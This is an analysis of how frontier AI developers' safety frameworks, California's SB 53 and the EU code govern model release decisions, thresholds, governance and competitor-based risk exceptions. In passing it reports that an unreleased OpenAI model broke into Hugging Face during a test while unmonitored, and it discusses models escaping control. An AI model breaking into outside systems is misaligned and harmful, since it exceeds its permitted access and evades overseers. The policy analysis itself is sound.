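| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Voluntary | Does not depend on legal computation thresholds | The most serious risks, as OpenAI defines them | "High" matches Tier 2 for biological and chemical threats |
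| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Apparently both | Google's frontier models | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Tracked and critical capability levels |

It is less clear whether Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon separate the two kinds of document. METR's December 2025 list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has one policy for each developer: Meta's Frontier AI Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework, Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI later gave its compliance document the same title as Microsoft's policy.

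METR compiled the list before SB 53 took effect, so it doesn't cover compliance documents that these companies may have added later. Brookings counts Meta and Microsoft among the roughly five to eight companies that the law covers. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta and xAI, like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Those frameworks could be either expanded single policies or new legal documents. None of these sources identifies the text that any of the four companies has designated under SB 53.

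The designation matters because SB 53 requires a company to comply with its framework. If a company publishes several safety documents without saying which one is its legal framework, outsiders can't easily tell which promises California could enforce. Anthropic and OpenAI have both identified which of their documents is the framework.

### Separate documents or a single one

Legal precision is one reason to separate the documents. SB 53 and the AI Act define the risks they cover differently, and a company may think neither definition best describes the dangers it worries about most. With a separate compliance document, the company can follow the statutory wording closely and revise that document when the law changes, without rewriting its own account of catastrophic risk.

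But a single document could also meet the need for precision. OpenAI's compliance framework already combines two legal definitions in one text. A company could likewise use California's definition of catastrophic risk in one part and set out its own broader or narrower concerns in another. The document would be longer, but readers could see the differences in one place.

The freedom to experiment is a better reason. Anthropic revised its voluntary policy four times between April and July 2026, and three of those revisions changed a capability threshold. It revised the threshold for automated research in April and again in July, after internal discussion of a difficult case. In that case, AI tools would greatly accelerate research, but the overall pace of progress would stay flat because other sources of progress were slowing. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, and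 acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In a legal framework, the duty to comply would have been a bigger obstacle to doing this than the duty to publish each change. Until Anthropic finished each revision, the law would have bound it to a definition that it already thought was wrong. Publishing would have been less of a problem, because SB 53 allows up to 30 days after a material change, and Anthropic already promises to publish a new version of its voluntary policy on or before the day it takes effect.

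The same duty makes it risky to put ambitious goals in a compliance document. Anthropic's voluntary policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which the company sets public targets for security and other safety work. Anthropic describes these targets as goals it will grade its progress against, not as hard commitments. If they were part of its SB 53 framework, California might treat a missed target as a violation, and Anthropic's lawyers would have good reason to ask for easier ones. A company may therefore put more ambitious plans in a separate voluntary policy than it would be willing to make legally binding.

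However, a company can also use the voluntary document for promises it should be willing to make binding. Keeping two documents also duplicates work. OpenAI has two names for nearly the same biological threshold, "High" and "Tier 2", and must keep the wording aligned whenever it revises either document. If it changes only one, the same test results could put a model over the threshold in one document but not the other.

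Employees may also be unsure which document to follow. Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy its "internal guidebook". Staff can anonymously report possible violations of it, and the company plans to commission an outside review of its compliance with the policy's procedures about once a year. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but it also conducts legal and compliance reviews to check that its risk management follows the Frontier Governance Framework. These descriptions suggest that safety staff at both companies work mainly from the voluntary policy, while lawyers check the result against the compliance document.

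This arrangement could work well where the documents agree. It is more worrying where the compliance framework covers a risk that the voluntary policy omits, as with cyberattacks at Anthropic. Employees who relied only on the Responsible Scaling Policy would find no threshold for a risk that Anthropic has told regulators it manages. Anthropic may well have internal procedures that address this gap, but its public documents don't explain how staff should use the policy and the framework together.

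The GovAI post argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needed to separate its documents. METR (2025) published a free safety framework template that a company could use as the starting point for a single document. The template draws mainly on the European code and secondarily on METR's comparison of company policies. It has sections on identifying risks, deciding whether they are acceptable and estimating when models will reach higher tiers. METR cautions that the template may not fully meet the code and isn't necessarily its idea of an ideal framework.

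Outside ratings are weak evidence of which approach works better. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel gave Anthropic a B- for its safety frameworks, OpenAI a C+ and Google a C, so the two companies with separate documents scored higher. But Anthropic and OpenAI also had higher overall grades than Google in the winter 2025 edition, before OpenAI published its second document. The panel was judging the companies' safety practices, and the number of documents may not have affected the grades.

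On balance, a single document seems better for anyone trying to understand a release decision, as long as it clearly separates binding rules from goals. Anthropic's voluntary policy does something similar, with a table that lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in the next. The obstacle is legal uncertainty, because a company that put its goals in its SB 53 framework could not be sure that California would treat them as goals rather than binding rules.

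## How a release decision is made inside a company

Most of OpenAI's procedure for approving a release comes from its voluntary Preparedness Framework, even for models the law covers, because the company's compliance framework refers to it for the details. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, is probably still in force.

OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the document no longer fit the systems the company was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the rewrite to two events. OpenAI had found that its new model Astra might have crossed the framework's highest threshold for cyberattacks, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. No replacement seems to have appeared since. OpenAI's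 *Path to Astra*, which announced the company's final judgement on Astra two weeks later, still used the framework's thresholds, and OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

OpenAI's practice has since moved ahead of the published text. The company now requires extra monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its more capable models. Classifiers track the model's internal activity, with the goal of raising an alarm within 30 minutes. Constantin reports that this adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that the company should also need structured safety documentation before it continues any such training run on a frontier model, and mentions that a framework to codify this is in progress. Version 2 contains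 neither rule, so while it is still the fullest public account of who decides on a release, it is an incomplete guide to what staff must do beforehand.

### From test scores to a threshold

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that may be much better at biology than anything it has released. Staff must first determine whether the Preparedness Framework applies. It covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an earlier safeguards review dealt with the risk. OpenAI includes every frontier model it plans to release, powerful agents that only its own staff use, and decisions such as letting customers fine-tune an existing model. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company, decides doubtful cases.

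The model then goes through automated tests. For each test, OpenAI chooses a score in advance, and a model that reaches it may have crossed the threshold. Testers want to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they use a variant that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available tools. The biology tests cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to the release of the agent, and include practical problems such as troubleshooting laboratory work and ordering ingredients online.

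The preset scores limit discretion more than anything else in the procedure, because staff cannot easily explain away a result that exceeds a threshold they chose earlier. But the framework does not list the scores, and OpenAI can revise the tests. The law adds little at this step, because neither SB 53 nor the European code sets such thresholds.

Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve laboratory studies, tests by outside evaluators, or experts trying to get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI promises outside tests only if it thinks the release warrants them and a suitable evaluator is available.

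The rest of the procedure depends mostly on judgement, including how much the group trusts the tests. The group may close the matter if every score is below its preset level, but it does not have to conclude that the model has crossed the threshold if a score is above that level.

OpenAI can also act before it has determined whether a model has reached a threshold. In August 2026, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest cyber threshold. While testing continued, the company paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Similarly, under the framework, staff start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold.

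A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the next level, "Critical", poses a qualitatively new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development too. Version 2 does not specify the safeguards for "Critical", but it requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. With Astra, the company seems to have set out the required safeguards in its September announcement instead. This may well satisfy the rule, which does not say where OpenAI must specify them, but it meant the public saw the standard only after OpenAI had built the model.

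### Safeguards and the risk that remains

If the Safety Advisory Group finds that the biology model has reached the High capability threshold, staff list the plausible ways the planned release could lead to severe harm. They choose safeguards against each one, then decide how to measure the safeguards' effectiveness and how effective they must be. OpenAI treats malicious users and misaligned models as separate problems.

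OpenAI can argue that a model is protected against malicious users because they won't be able to get dangerous help from it, because monitoring will catch them in time, or because only trustworthy people will have access. The evidence could be the results of a public contest to break the model's refusals, the time OpenAI takes to fix a known weakness, or the number of accounts a tester can open before anyone notices. OpenAI presents these as examples rather than requirements, so it decides which safeguards to use and how well they must work.

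OpenAI can reuse safeguards from earlier releases, and expects most releases to need few new ones. Reuse is sensible for a minor update but riskier for a much more capable model, unless someone checks that the old safeguards still suit it.

Staff write a Safeguards Report that describes the paths to harm, the evidence for each safeguard and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the framework defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release.

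The framework sets no numerical limit on risk, but under it the group should keep its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating the risk. Any company would want that from its reviewers, but in a close case it could make the group more likely to recommend release.

The compliance framework matters more at this step than in testing. It requires OpenAI to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. The justification must cover much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, because the legal definition starts at 50 deaths. The company still decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable.

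### The final decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership", which the Preparedness Framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, since OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, which it can renew, and chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions needed within the group. A member who often objected to launches might reasonably worry about reappointment.

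The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions. It can review them and demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework does not require the committee's consent before a release, or guarantee that the committee will hear about a decision before the launch. If the board reversed a decision after the launch, OpenAI could cut off access to a model on its own servers, but could not undo help the model had already given an attacker.

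The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited "exercise systemic risk oversight" for models in the EU under the compliance framework. OpenAI does not describe these directors voting separately on each release. They could presumably refuse to offer a model in the EU, since their company is responsible for complying with the European code, but they would be overruling the chief executive of the wider group. It seems more likely that they review a decision made in San Francisco.

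The European code is more specific about oversight than about who should make the decision. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of company policies with the code lists the roles that signatories must assign, including a board committee or independent body that oversees risk management, a member of management who supports and monitors it, and someone, such as a head of internal audit, who assures the board that the process is adequate. A company can fill all these roles and still let its chief executive decide whether to release a model.

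Once leadership approves the biology model, OpenAI documents its assessment in a Safety and Security Model Report, which also serves as the transparency report under SB 53. It publishes details in a system card or similar report at launch. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also commits to publishing the reasoning behind its decision for major deployments. OpenAI records the Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning internally, and employees can request a summary of the group's recommendation. The framework does not commit OpenAI to giving the public that summary, so an outsider could read the whole system card without learning that leadership had overruled the group.

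### Anthropic and the timing of Risk Reports

At Anthropic, the chief executive decides jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for implementing the Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, interprets the policy in doubtful cases and checks major contracts against it. Unlike OpenAI's advisers, the officer has a formal share in the decision. Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, does not specify what happens if the two disagree, and the officer, as an employee, may find it hard to keep opposing the chief executive.

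Anthropic bases the decision largely on a Risk Report. Internal experts draft it, colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. The report must explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks, whereas OpenAI's advisers judge only whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Anthropic's test could in principle allow a higher risk if the expected benefits were large enough.

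After approving a report, the two executives share it and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors. The report needs approval from the board and the Trust only if an argument from marginal risk plays a major role. Under version 2.2 of the policy, which applied until February 2026, the executives had to take their decisions to both bodies "before moving forward", according to the Future of Life Institute. Version 3.4 requires them only to share the decision promptly after making it.

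Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so many releases fall between reports. Each report describes the company's models as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. For example, a report published on 1 March with a coverage date of 10 February would not cover a model released on 10 March, and the next report might not appear until 1 September.

If the March model is significantly more capable than any model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must publish a separate analysis of it. If the model is only slightly better, the voluntary policy requires no new analysis, and the company relies on the reasoning in its last Risk Report, along with the system card and the transparency report that SB 53 requires. Anthropic has also promised to keep its safeguards in line with those the Risk Report describes, or to report noteworthy changes,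 usually in the next report.

The gap could matter if small improvements added up, so that each release looked only slightly more capable than the one before it but the last was far ahead of anything in the Risk Report. Anthropic's wording partly guards against this, because the comparison is with models whose risks the company has publicly analysed, not with the latest release. However, a system card can count as a public analysis, so a brief discussion of risks in each card could keep raising the baseline.

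The slower schedule makes sense because Anthropic wants its Risk Reports to be more thorough than its system cards and to stay applicable for several months. A team that had to finish one for every launch would have less time to question its own assumptions. The policy also requires each report to discuss whether earlier decisions to deploy certain internal models between reports still seem reasonable in light of new information. Anthropic does not make an equivalent promise to re-examine each public release.

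Outside reviewers can criticise a Risk Report but cannot delay a release. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the two executives have made their decision. The policy requires outside review only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review in other cases, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. At least 200 employees also see the full report, so people with technical knowledge can object, but they have no vote on the release.

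### Google DeepMind's councils

Google's safety councils appear to have had more formal authority than OpenAI's advisory group. When a model reached an alert threshold under version 2.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company drew up a response plan, which "appropriate" governance bodies had to review and approve. The Future of Life Institute gives as examples Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviewed how the company was implementing the framework.

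But the framework listed these councils only as examples, joined by "and/or", so no particular one had to approve a given plan. It is also unclear whether the councils still have this power. The institute was comparing version 3.0 but had to take its description of the councils from version 2.0, which suggests that the newer text was less specific. GovAI's criticism of version 3.1 on the same point makes this more likely. Google may have a strict internal procedure, but outsiders cannot tell from its published framework who could stop a release.

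Meta and xAI have disclosed even less about who decides. Meta leaves approval to a leadership team whose members it does not name, and xAI does not explicitly define how it reaches a deployment decision, as the Future of Life Institute notes.

### Changing the rules

A rule can delay a release only if the executives who want the release cannot simply rewrite the rule. OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in how easily executives can rewrite the rules than in how they make the release decision.

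| Document | Who proposes a change | Who approves it | Who oversees the change | When the company publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No fixed list; the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposals and makes a recommendation | The chief executive or a designee | The board's Safety and Security Committee; the board can reverse the decision | No deadline |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | The Safety Advisory Group, executives, or the heads of safety, preparedness, security, compliance and legal | No named approver; the legal function oversees the process | The Safety and Security Committee and OpenAI Ireland's directors, for material changes | Within 30 days of a material update |
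| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board | On or before the day it takes effect |

OpenAI's chief executive can approve a release and also approve a change to the voluntary rule blocking it, unless the board steps in. Anthropic's chief executive can usually approve a release without the board's consent, but needs the board's approval to change the safety policy. This difference is meaningful, but it hasn't made Anthropic's policy hard to change. The company revised it frequently in 2026.

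OpenAI's lawyers have a stronger role in the compliance framework. They determine which updates it needs to remain adequate, for reasons such as a change in the law, a new industry standard or an incident at another company. OpenAI presents material changes to its two boards "for oversight", apparently without asking for their approval. Lawyers are well placed to keep the text in line with the statutes but less well placed to notice that a biological threshold no longer matches what the models can do, so safety staff need to propose that kind of change.

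### Late evidence and conflicting responsibilities

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires tests before deployment but sets no minimum time between the end of testing and the decision. If the biology results arrived the evening before a planned launch, the Safety Advisory Group could read them overnight and still comply. It could also ask for a delay, but by then marketing plans, customers and competitors would all make the launch harder to postpone. Testing can overrun even when a company has set itself a deadline, as one round of Anthropic's evaluations did in the first year of its policy.

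David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and helped draft its Preparedness Framework, wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson knows the procedure well, but he criticizes the company's culture and does not identify a release whose tests came too late. Both accounts could be true, because a company can stop for a serious warning and still rush its routine reviews.

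The procedure can also fail before testing begins. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said publicly that the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Rules that apply only to sufficiently dangerous models require a company to predict how dangerous a model will be. The new monitoring requirement reduces this problem for the most capable models, but OpenAI still has to judge which models are capable enough to need monitoring.

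Good reports also need people with the time and standing to write them. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists. The team compiled the safeguards evidence for GPT-5 in 2025, so the conflicting accounts leave it unclear who now prepares the material that the Safety Advisory Group reads.

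The most serious weakness is probably that the chief executive, at both OpenAI and Anthropic, is responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors but also accepts the remaining risk. A successful launch brings customers within days, while the harm it might cause is uncertain and would fall mostly on other people. Even an honest executive could read ambiguous test results too favourably under that pressure.

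There is a case for letting the chief executive decide. A chief executive has the authority to delay a product and move staff to safety work, and everyone knows whom to blame if the decision goes wrong. A safety committee with a veto could become timid, or executives could fill it with allies. But the company could keep the chief executive responsible and still require the board's consent before it releases a model above its highest threshold. It could also publish its safety advisers' recommendation with the system card, so that overruling them would at least expose the company to public criticism.

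## Which document governs when they differ

Each document permits a developer certain options for a finished model, such as offering it to everyone, offering it only to vetted users, or holding it back. The developer may lawfully choose only an option permitted by every document that binds it. For example, a worldwide release must be permitted by both the European code and the company's California framework. A voluntary policy narrows the options further, but only while the company keeps the policy.

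The strictest binding rule governs on each point, so different documents can govern different points. OpenAI's compliance framework covers single incidents with just over 50 deaths, while its Preparedness Framework starts at thousands. But only the Preparedness Framework requires an automatic halt to development when a model reaches "Critical" before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. When both documents apply to a model, OpenAI has to use the compliance framework's lower harm threshold and also follow the Preparedness Framework's halt requirement.

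The documents also differ in legal force. California can enforce the framework a company has designated under SB 53. Signing the European code is voluntary, so a company could presumably withdraw, but it would still have to comply with Article 55 of the AI Act. A purely voluntary policy has no legal force. If OpenAI's chief executive amends the Preparedness Framework, or Anthropic's board amends the Responsible Scaling Policy, to allow a release that the old text ruled out, the company can go ahead as long as the law permits it.

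However, a company can't simply ignore a voluntary policy while it stands. It could drop the policy openly, but if it disregarded the policy while still presenting it as its practice, it might violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

When the documents differ, a company can usually comply with all of them by following the strictest. A true conflict arises only when one document requires what another forbids. This is nearly impossible for the decision to release a model, because none of the documents requires a company to release anything, so withholding the model always complies with all of them.

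Conflicts are more likely over duties that accompany a release, such as publishing or reporting. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example from online safety that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, gave on 1 December 2026. Some laws require services to verify users' ages but restrict collecting or keeping the personal information that could verify them. Schruers warned that some services might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult.

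### Three models under the same documents

Three hypothetical models show how the rule works. In each case, the developer has revenue above $500 million, has signed the European code and wants to sell in both California and the EU.

The first is a compact general-purpose model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. It can meaningfully help a novice make a known pathogen, and it has no safeguards yet. The second is a harmless model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, perhaps inefficiently or on data with the dangerous biology removed. The third is a leaky model, also trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. It has the same dangerous ability as the compact model, and its safeguards work only part of the time. The remaining risk is higher than its developer considers acceptable, but a competitor already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

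| Document | Compact model | Harmless model | Leaky model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No general release until the risk is acceptable | Release after a full assessment and a model report | No general release until the risk is acceptable |
| California SB 53 | Does not apply | Release with a transparency report | Depends on the company's own framework |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | No deployment until safeguards reduce the risk enough | Release | No deployment until safeguards reduce the risk enough |
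| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No release until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Release if the test results raise no concern | OpenAI may accept weaker safeguards, on three conditions |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Release only with the existing protections against weapons misuse | Release | Release possible, with extra analysis and sometimes approval by the board and the Trust |

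The compact model falls below California's threshold but above Europe's. OpenAI's compliance framework would cover it because the framework includes models with systemic risk under European law. Breaching the framework for this model would probably not violate SB 53, though, since the California law requires a framework only for models above its own threshold. In California, then, the voluntary policy would be the main constraint on the model.

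If the compact model had used 5 × 10^24 operations, it would also fall below Europe's default threshold, and a voluntary policy might be the only one of these documents that restricted its release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses such cases by covering distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) that show an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. A company that abandoned its voluntary policy would lose this protection, and compact models are also the cheapest for a thief or a small group to run.

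By law, the harmless model's developer must complete the European assessment and a report for each regime, while the voluntary policies may require little beyond routine tests. The legal paperwork determines when the model can be released, but no document gives a reason to withhold it.

### A risk too high, but lower than a competitor's

The leaky model is much harder, because the voluntary policies allow an argument from marginal risk, which the legal documents don't mention.

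Both companies define at least some of their capability thresholds against a fixed past baseline, so the leaky model doesn't drop below them when a competitor releases something similar. OpenAI measures biological help against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic defines its higher weapons threshold against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The companies consider competitors' models later, when they decide how much remaining risk to accept.

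Anthropic may justify going ahead partly on marginal risk. If it does so while thinking that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, its Risk Report must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its assessment, what benefits come from keeping or advancing its models, and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

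The policy doesn't define the "major role" that makes approval by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust necessary, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would probably be the first to judge whether they need that approval. The approval is also tied to a Risk Report, and the policy doesn't explain how it would work for a model released between reports.

An appendix to the policy adds three commitments that depend on competitors:

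- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk.
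- If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these would hold back the leaky model. "Highly capable" means past the threshold for automated AI research, but the leaky model's danger is biological. Even if the model were past that threshold, Anthropic would have no lead over a competitor whose model is equally capable and whose safeguards are weak. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement.

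Anthropic's policy has always had some exception based on what competitors do. GovAI traces it to a footnote in the first version that allowed looser restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Those versions started from strict safeguards that Anthropic could lower, while the current one starts from more modest safeguards that Anthropic promises to strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

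OpenAI still starts from its own standard, but its Preparedness Framework lets it lower the safeguards it requires for a given kind of capability. It must first rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability of that kind without comparable safeguards, and find that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

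Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it. The conditions address some of the worries, since OpenAI can't loosen its safeguards secretly or make them weaker than its competitor's. But the least careful competitor still determines how far OpenAI may loosen them. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards if the competitor later improves or withdraws its model.

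The European code instead requires a signatory to decide whether the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, with a safety margin. A developer could argue that little risk stems from a model if attackers already have a more dangerous one. The code gives this argument some support, since it lists the capabilities of other models on the market among the information a provider may gather.

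The stricter reading still seems better. If an attacker uses the leaky model to make a pathogen, the harm stems from that model in the ordinary sense, even if another model would have worked as well. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, the rules on theft exempt models weaker than a freely downloadable one. The drafters could have written a similar exception into the test of acceptable risk, but they did not. They also asked that the text be interpreted to serve the goal of reducing systemic risk, with particular weight on precaution where the science is incomplete.

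OpenAI's compliance framework leads to the same conclusion. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model above acceptable risk, with no exception for competitors. California can enforce that commitment, so the compliance framework should govern the leaky model at OpenAI even if all the conditions in the Preparedness Framework are met. OpenAI would have to raise the level of risk it accepts under the compliance framework before it could rely on the competitor clause.

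There may be a way round this, because the compliance framework doesn't define the acceptable level. It relies on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group, and under the Preparedness Framework, that group is supposed to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models. The group could therefore let the competitor's release influence what it considers acceptable without invoking the competitor clause, and OpenAI would not have to meet the clause's conditions, including the public acknowledgement. OpenAI could close this gap by stating in the compliance framework whether the acceptable level can depend on competitors' models.

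The European code would prevent Anthropic from making a general release of the leaky model in the EU, even if the board and the Trust approved it. In California, whether Anthropic could release the model depends on what its Frontier Compliance Framework commits it to, since SB 53 contains no test of acceptable risk. Anthropic might consider releasing the model only outside Europe. A regulator could object because the commitment in the code also covers developing and using a model, but Anthropic could answer that the code exists to show compliance with an act about the European market.

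### Whether relative risk is a good reason to release

The case for relative reasoning is strongest when attackers can choose between models. Suppose the competitor's model creates a 2% chance per year that someone will use it to cause a catastrophe, and the leaky model alone would create a 1% chance. If the same attackers have access to both, they will prefer the one that is easier to misuse, and the total risk will stay near 2%. Withholding the leaky model would then deprive legitimate users of it and barely reduce the risk.

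The arithmetic changes if the risks are independent. A model that might escape its developer's control adds its own chance of disaster, whatever a competitor's model does. Independent risks of 2% and 1% combine to 2.98%, so the second risk adds nearly its full 1%. With five developers at 1% each, the total is about 4.9%, and each developer could justify going ahead by truthfully saying that the other four together pose about four times the risk it adds.

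OpenAI's first condition should catch this problem, because an independent risk raises the overall risk. Anthropic's policy has no such condition. Its definition of marginal risk refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". That makes sense for a single company, but much less when five companies all treat one another's risks as unavoidable.

Another reason to state the comparison openly is honesty. GovAI compares three options for a company that can't make its models safe enough while others race ahead. The company could pause and fall behind. It could keep a strict commitment and use an escape clause, which would tempt it to claim that its model added little risk even when that was untrue. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and publish more about its risks. GovAI considers this last option the best.

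But GovAI also thinks the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would credibly show that the company takes the danger seriously and could push others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptably high while defending the release would attract less attention. Other companies might also cite the change to weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency.

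Companies know little about one another's safeguards, which makes competitor commitments hard to apply in practice. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its own applies. OpenAI holds itself to a higher standard, rigorous confirmation, but a competitor has little reason to reveal its weaknesses. Both companies would have to judge the evidence themselves, when one interpretation would allow them to launch.

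On balance, relative risk is a reasonable consideration for misuse that a competitor's model already makes easy, but a poor one for loss of control. A company acting alone can also defend using it much more easily than lawmakers can, because lawmakers can bind every developer at once. An absolute legal test removes the fear of falling behind where it applies. The European test does not bind non-signatories such as Meta in the same way, and California has no such test, so the problem Anthropic describes remains in much of the market.

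### Definitions, deadlines and redactions

Differences in definition matter most for medium-sized disasters. If OpenAI's safeguards made the risk of thousands of deaths very low but left a substantial risk of an attack that killed 300, the Preparedness Framework might permit the release and the compliance framework might not. The compliance framework would govern. But OpenAI could miss the problem if it designed its tests around the larger disaster.

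OpenAI's process for handling safety incidents reduces this danger. OpenAI first applies the broad definitions in its incident response plan, which suit quick operational decisions, and then checks each incident against the legal criteria for reporting. The same order would work for release decisions, with staff first looking for every serious harm and lawyers then sorting the harms by statute.

Deadlines rarely conflict, because a company can meet all of them by working to the earliest. If OpenAI confirmed a material change to its European framework, it would have to give the AI Office access to the unredacted text within five business days, while California's law would allow 30 days to publish the corresponding change and its justification. Both regimes call for a yearly review of the framework, and OpenAI covers both with one assessment.

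A voluntary deadline is sometimes tighter than the legal one. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model could pose risks of sabotage or automated research significantly beyond those it has publicly analysed. The public would then get information that only officials receive under California law.

Redaction is a more likely source of conflict, because one law may require a company to publish what another forbids it to reveal. SB 53 avoids most such conflicts by allowing redactions that are necessary to comply with federal or state law. According to *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers must keep the unredacted information for five years, so the state could later check whether a redaction was justified.

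Anthropic's voluntary policy lists more possible reasons for redacting a Risk Report than California allows for a transparency report. Its list, which is not exhaustive, includes contracts with third parties and personal privacy. A confidentiality clause in a customer contract could therefore justify removing a passage from a Risk Report but not from the California transparency report, unless the passage was also a trade secret or fell under another of California's exceptions. If Anthropic used the same text in both documents, it would have to follow California's shorter list.

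The European code lets companies withhold less from the regulator but more from the public. The AI Office receives the framework unredacted and must keep it confidential. A company can therefore describe its security in full to the regulator, publish only a summary, and comply with both regimes. The public may have no way to tell whether the two versions support the same conclusion.

### When only one document changes

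OpenAI's unfinished rewrite of its Preparedness Framework shows how that document and the compliance framework can come to differ. Much of the old text dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and OpenAI's models have begun to reach the thresholds it set out that year. The compliance framework copies some of those thresholds almost word for word. Its highest cyber tier has nearly the same definition as "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework, the level OpenAI assigned to Astra in September 2026.

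Suppose the rewrite of the voluntary policy raised the threshold for "Critical" so that a model like Astra no longer met it. The model would still be in Tier 3 of the compliance framework, and California could still hold OpenAI to the safeguards that framework requires. If the rewrite lowered the threshold, the voluntary policy would require more caution than the law. The stricter document would govern in both cases, but in the first, staff who had learned only the new thresholds might not notice that the compliance framework was stricter.

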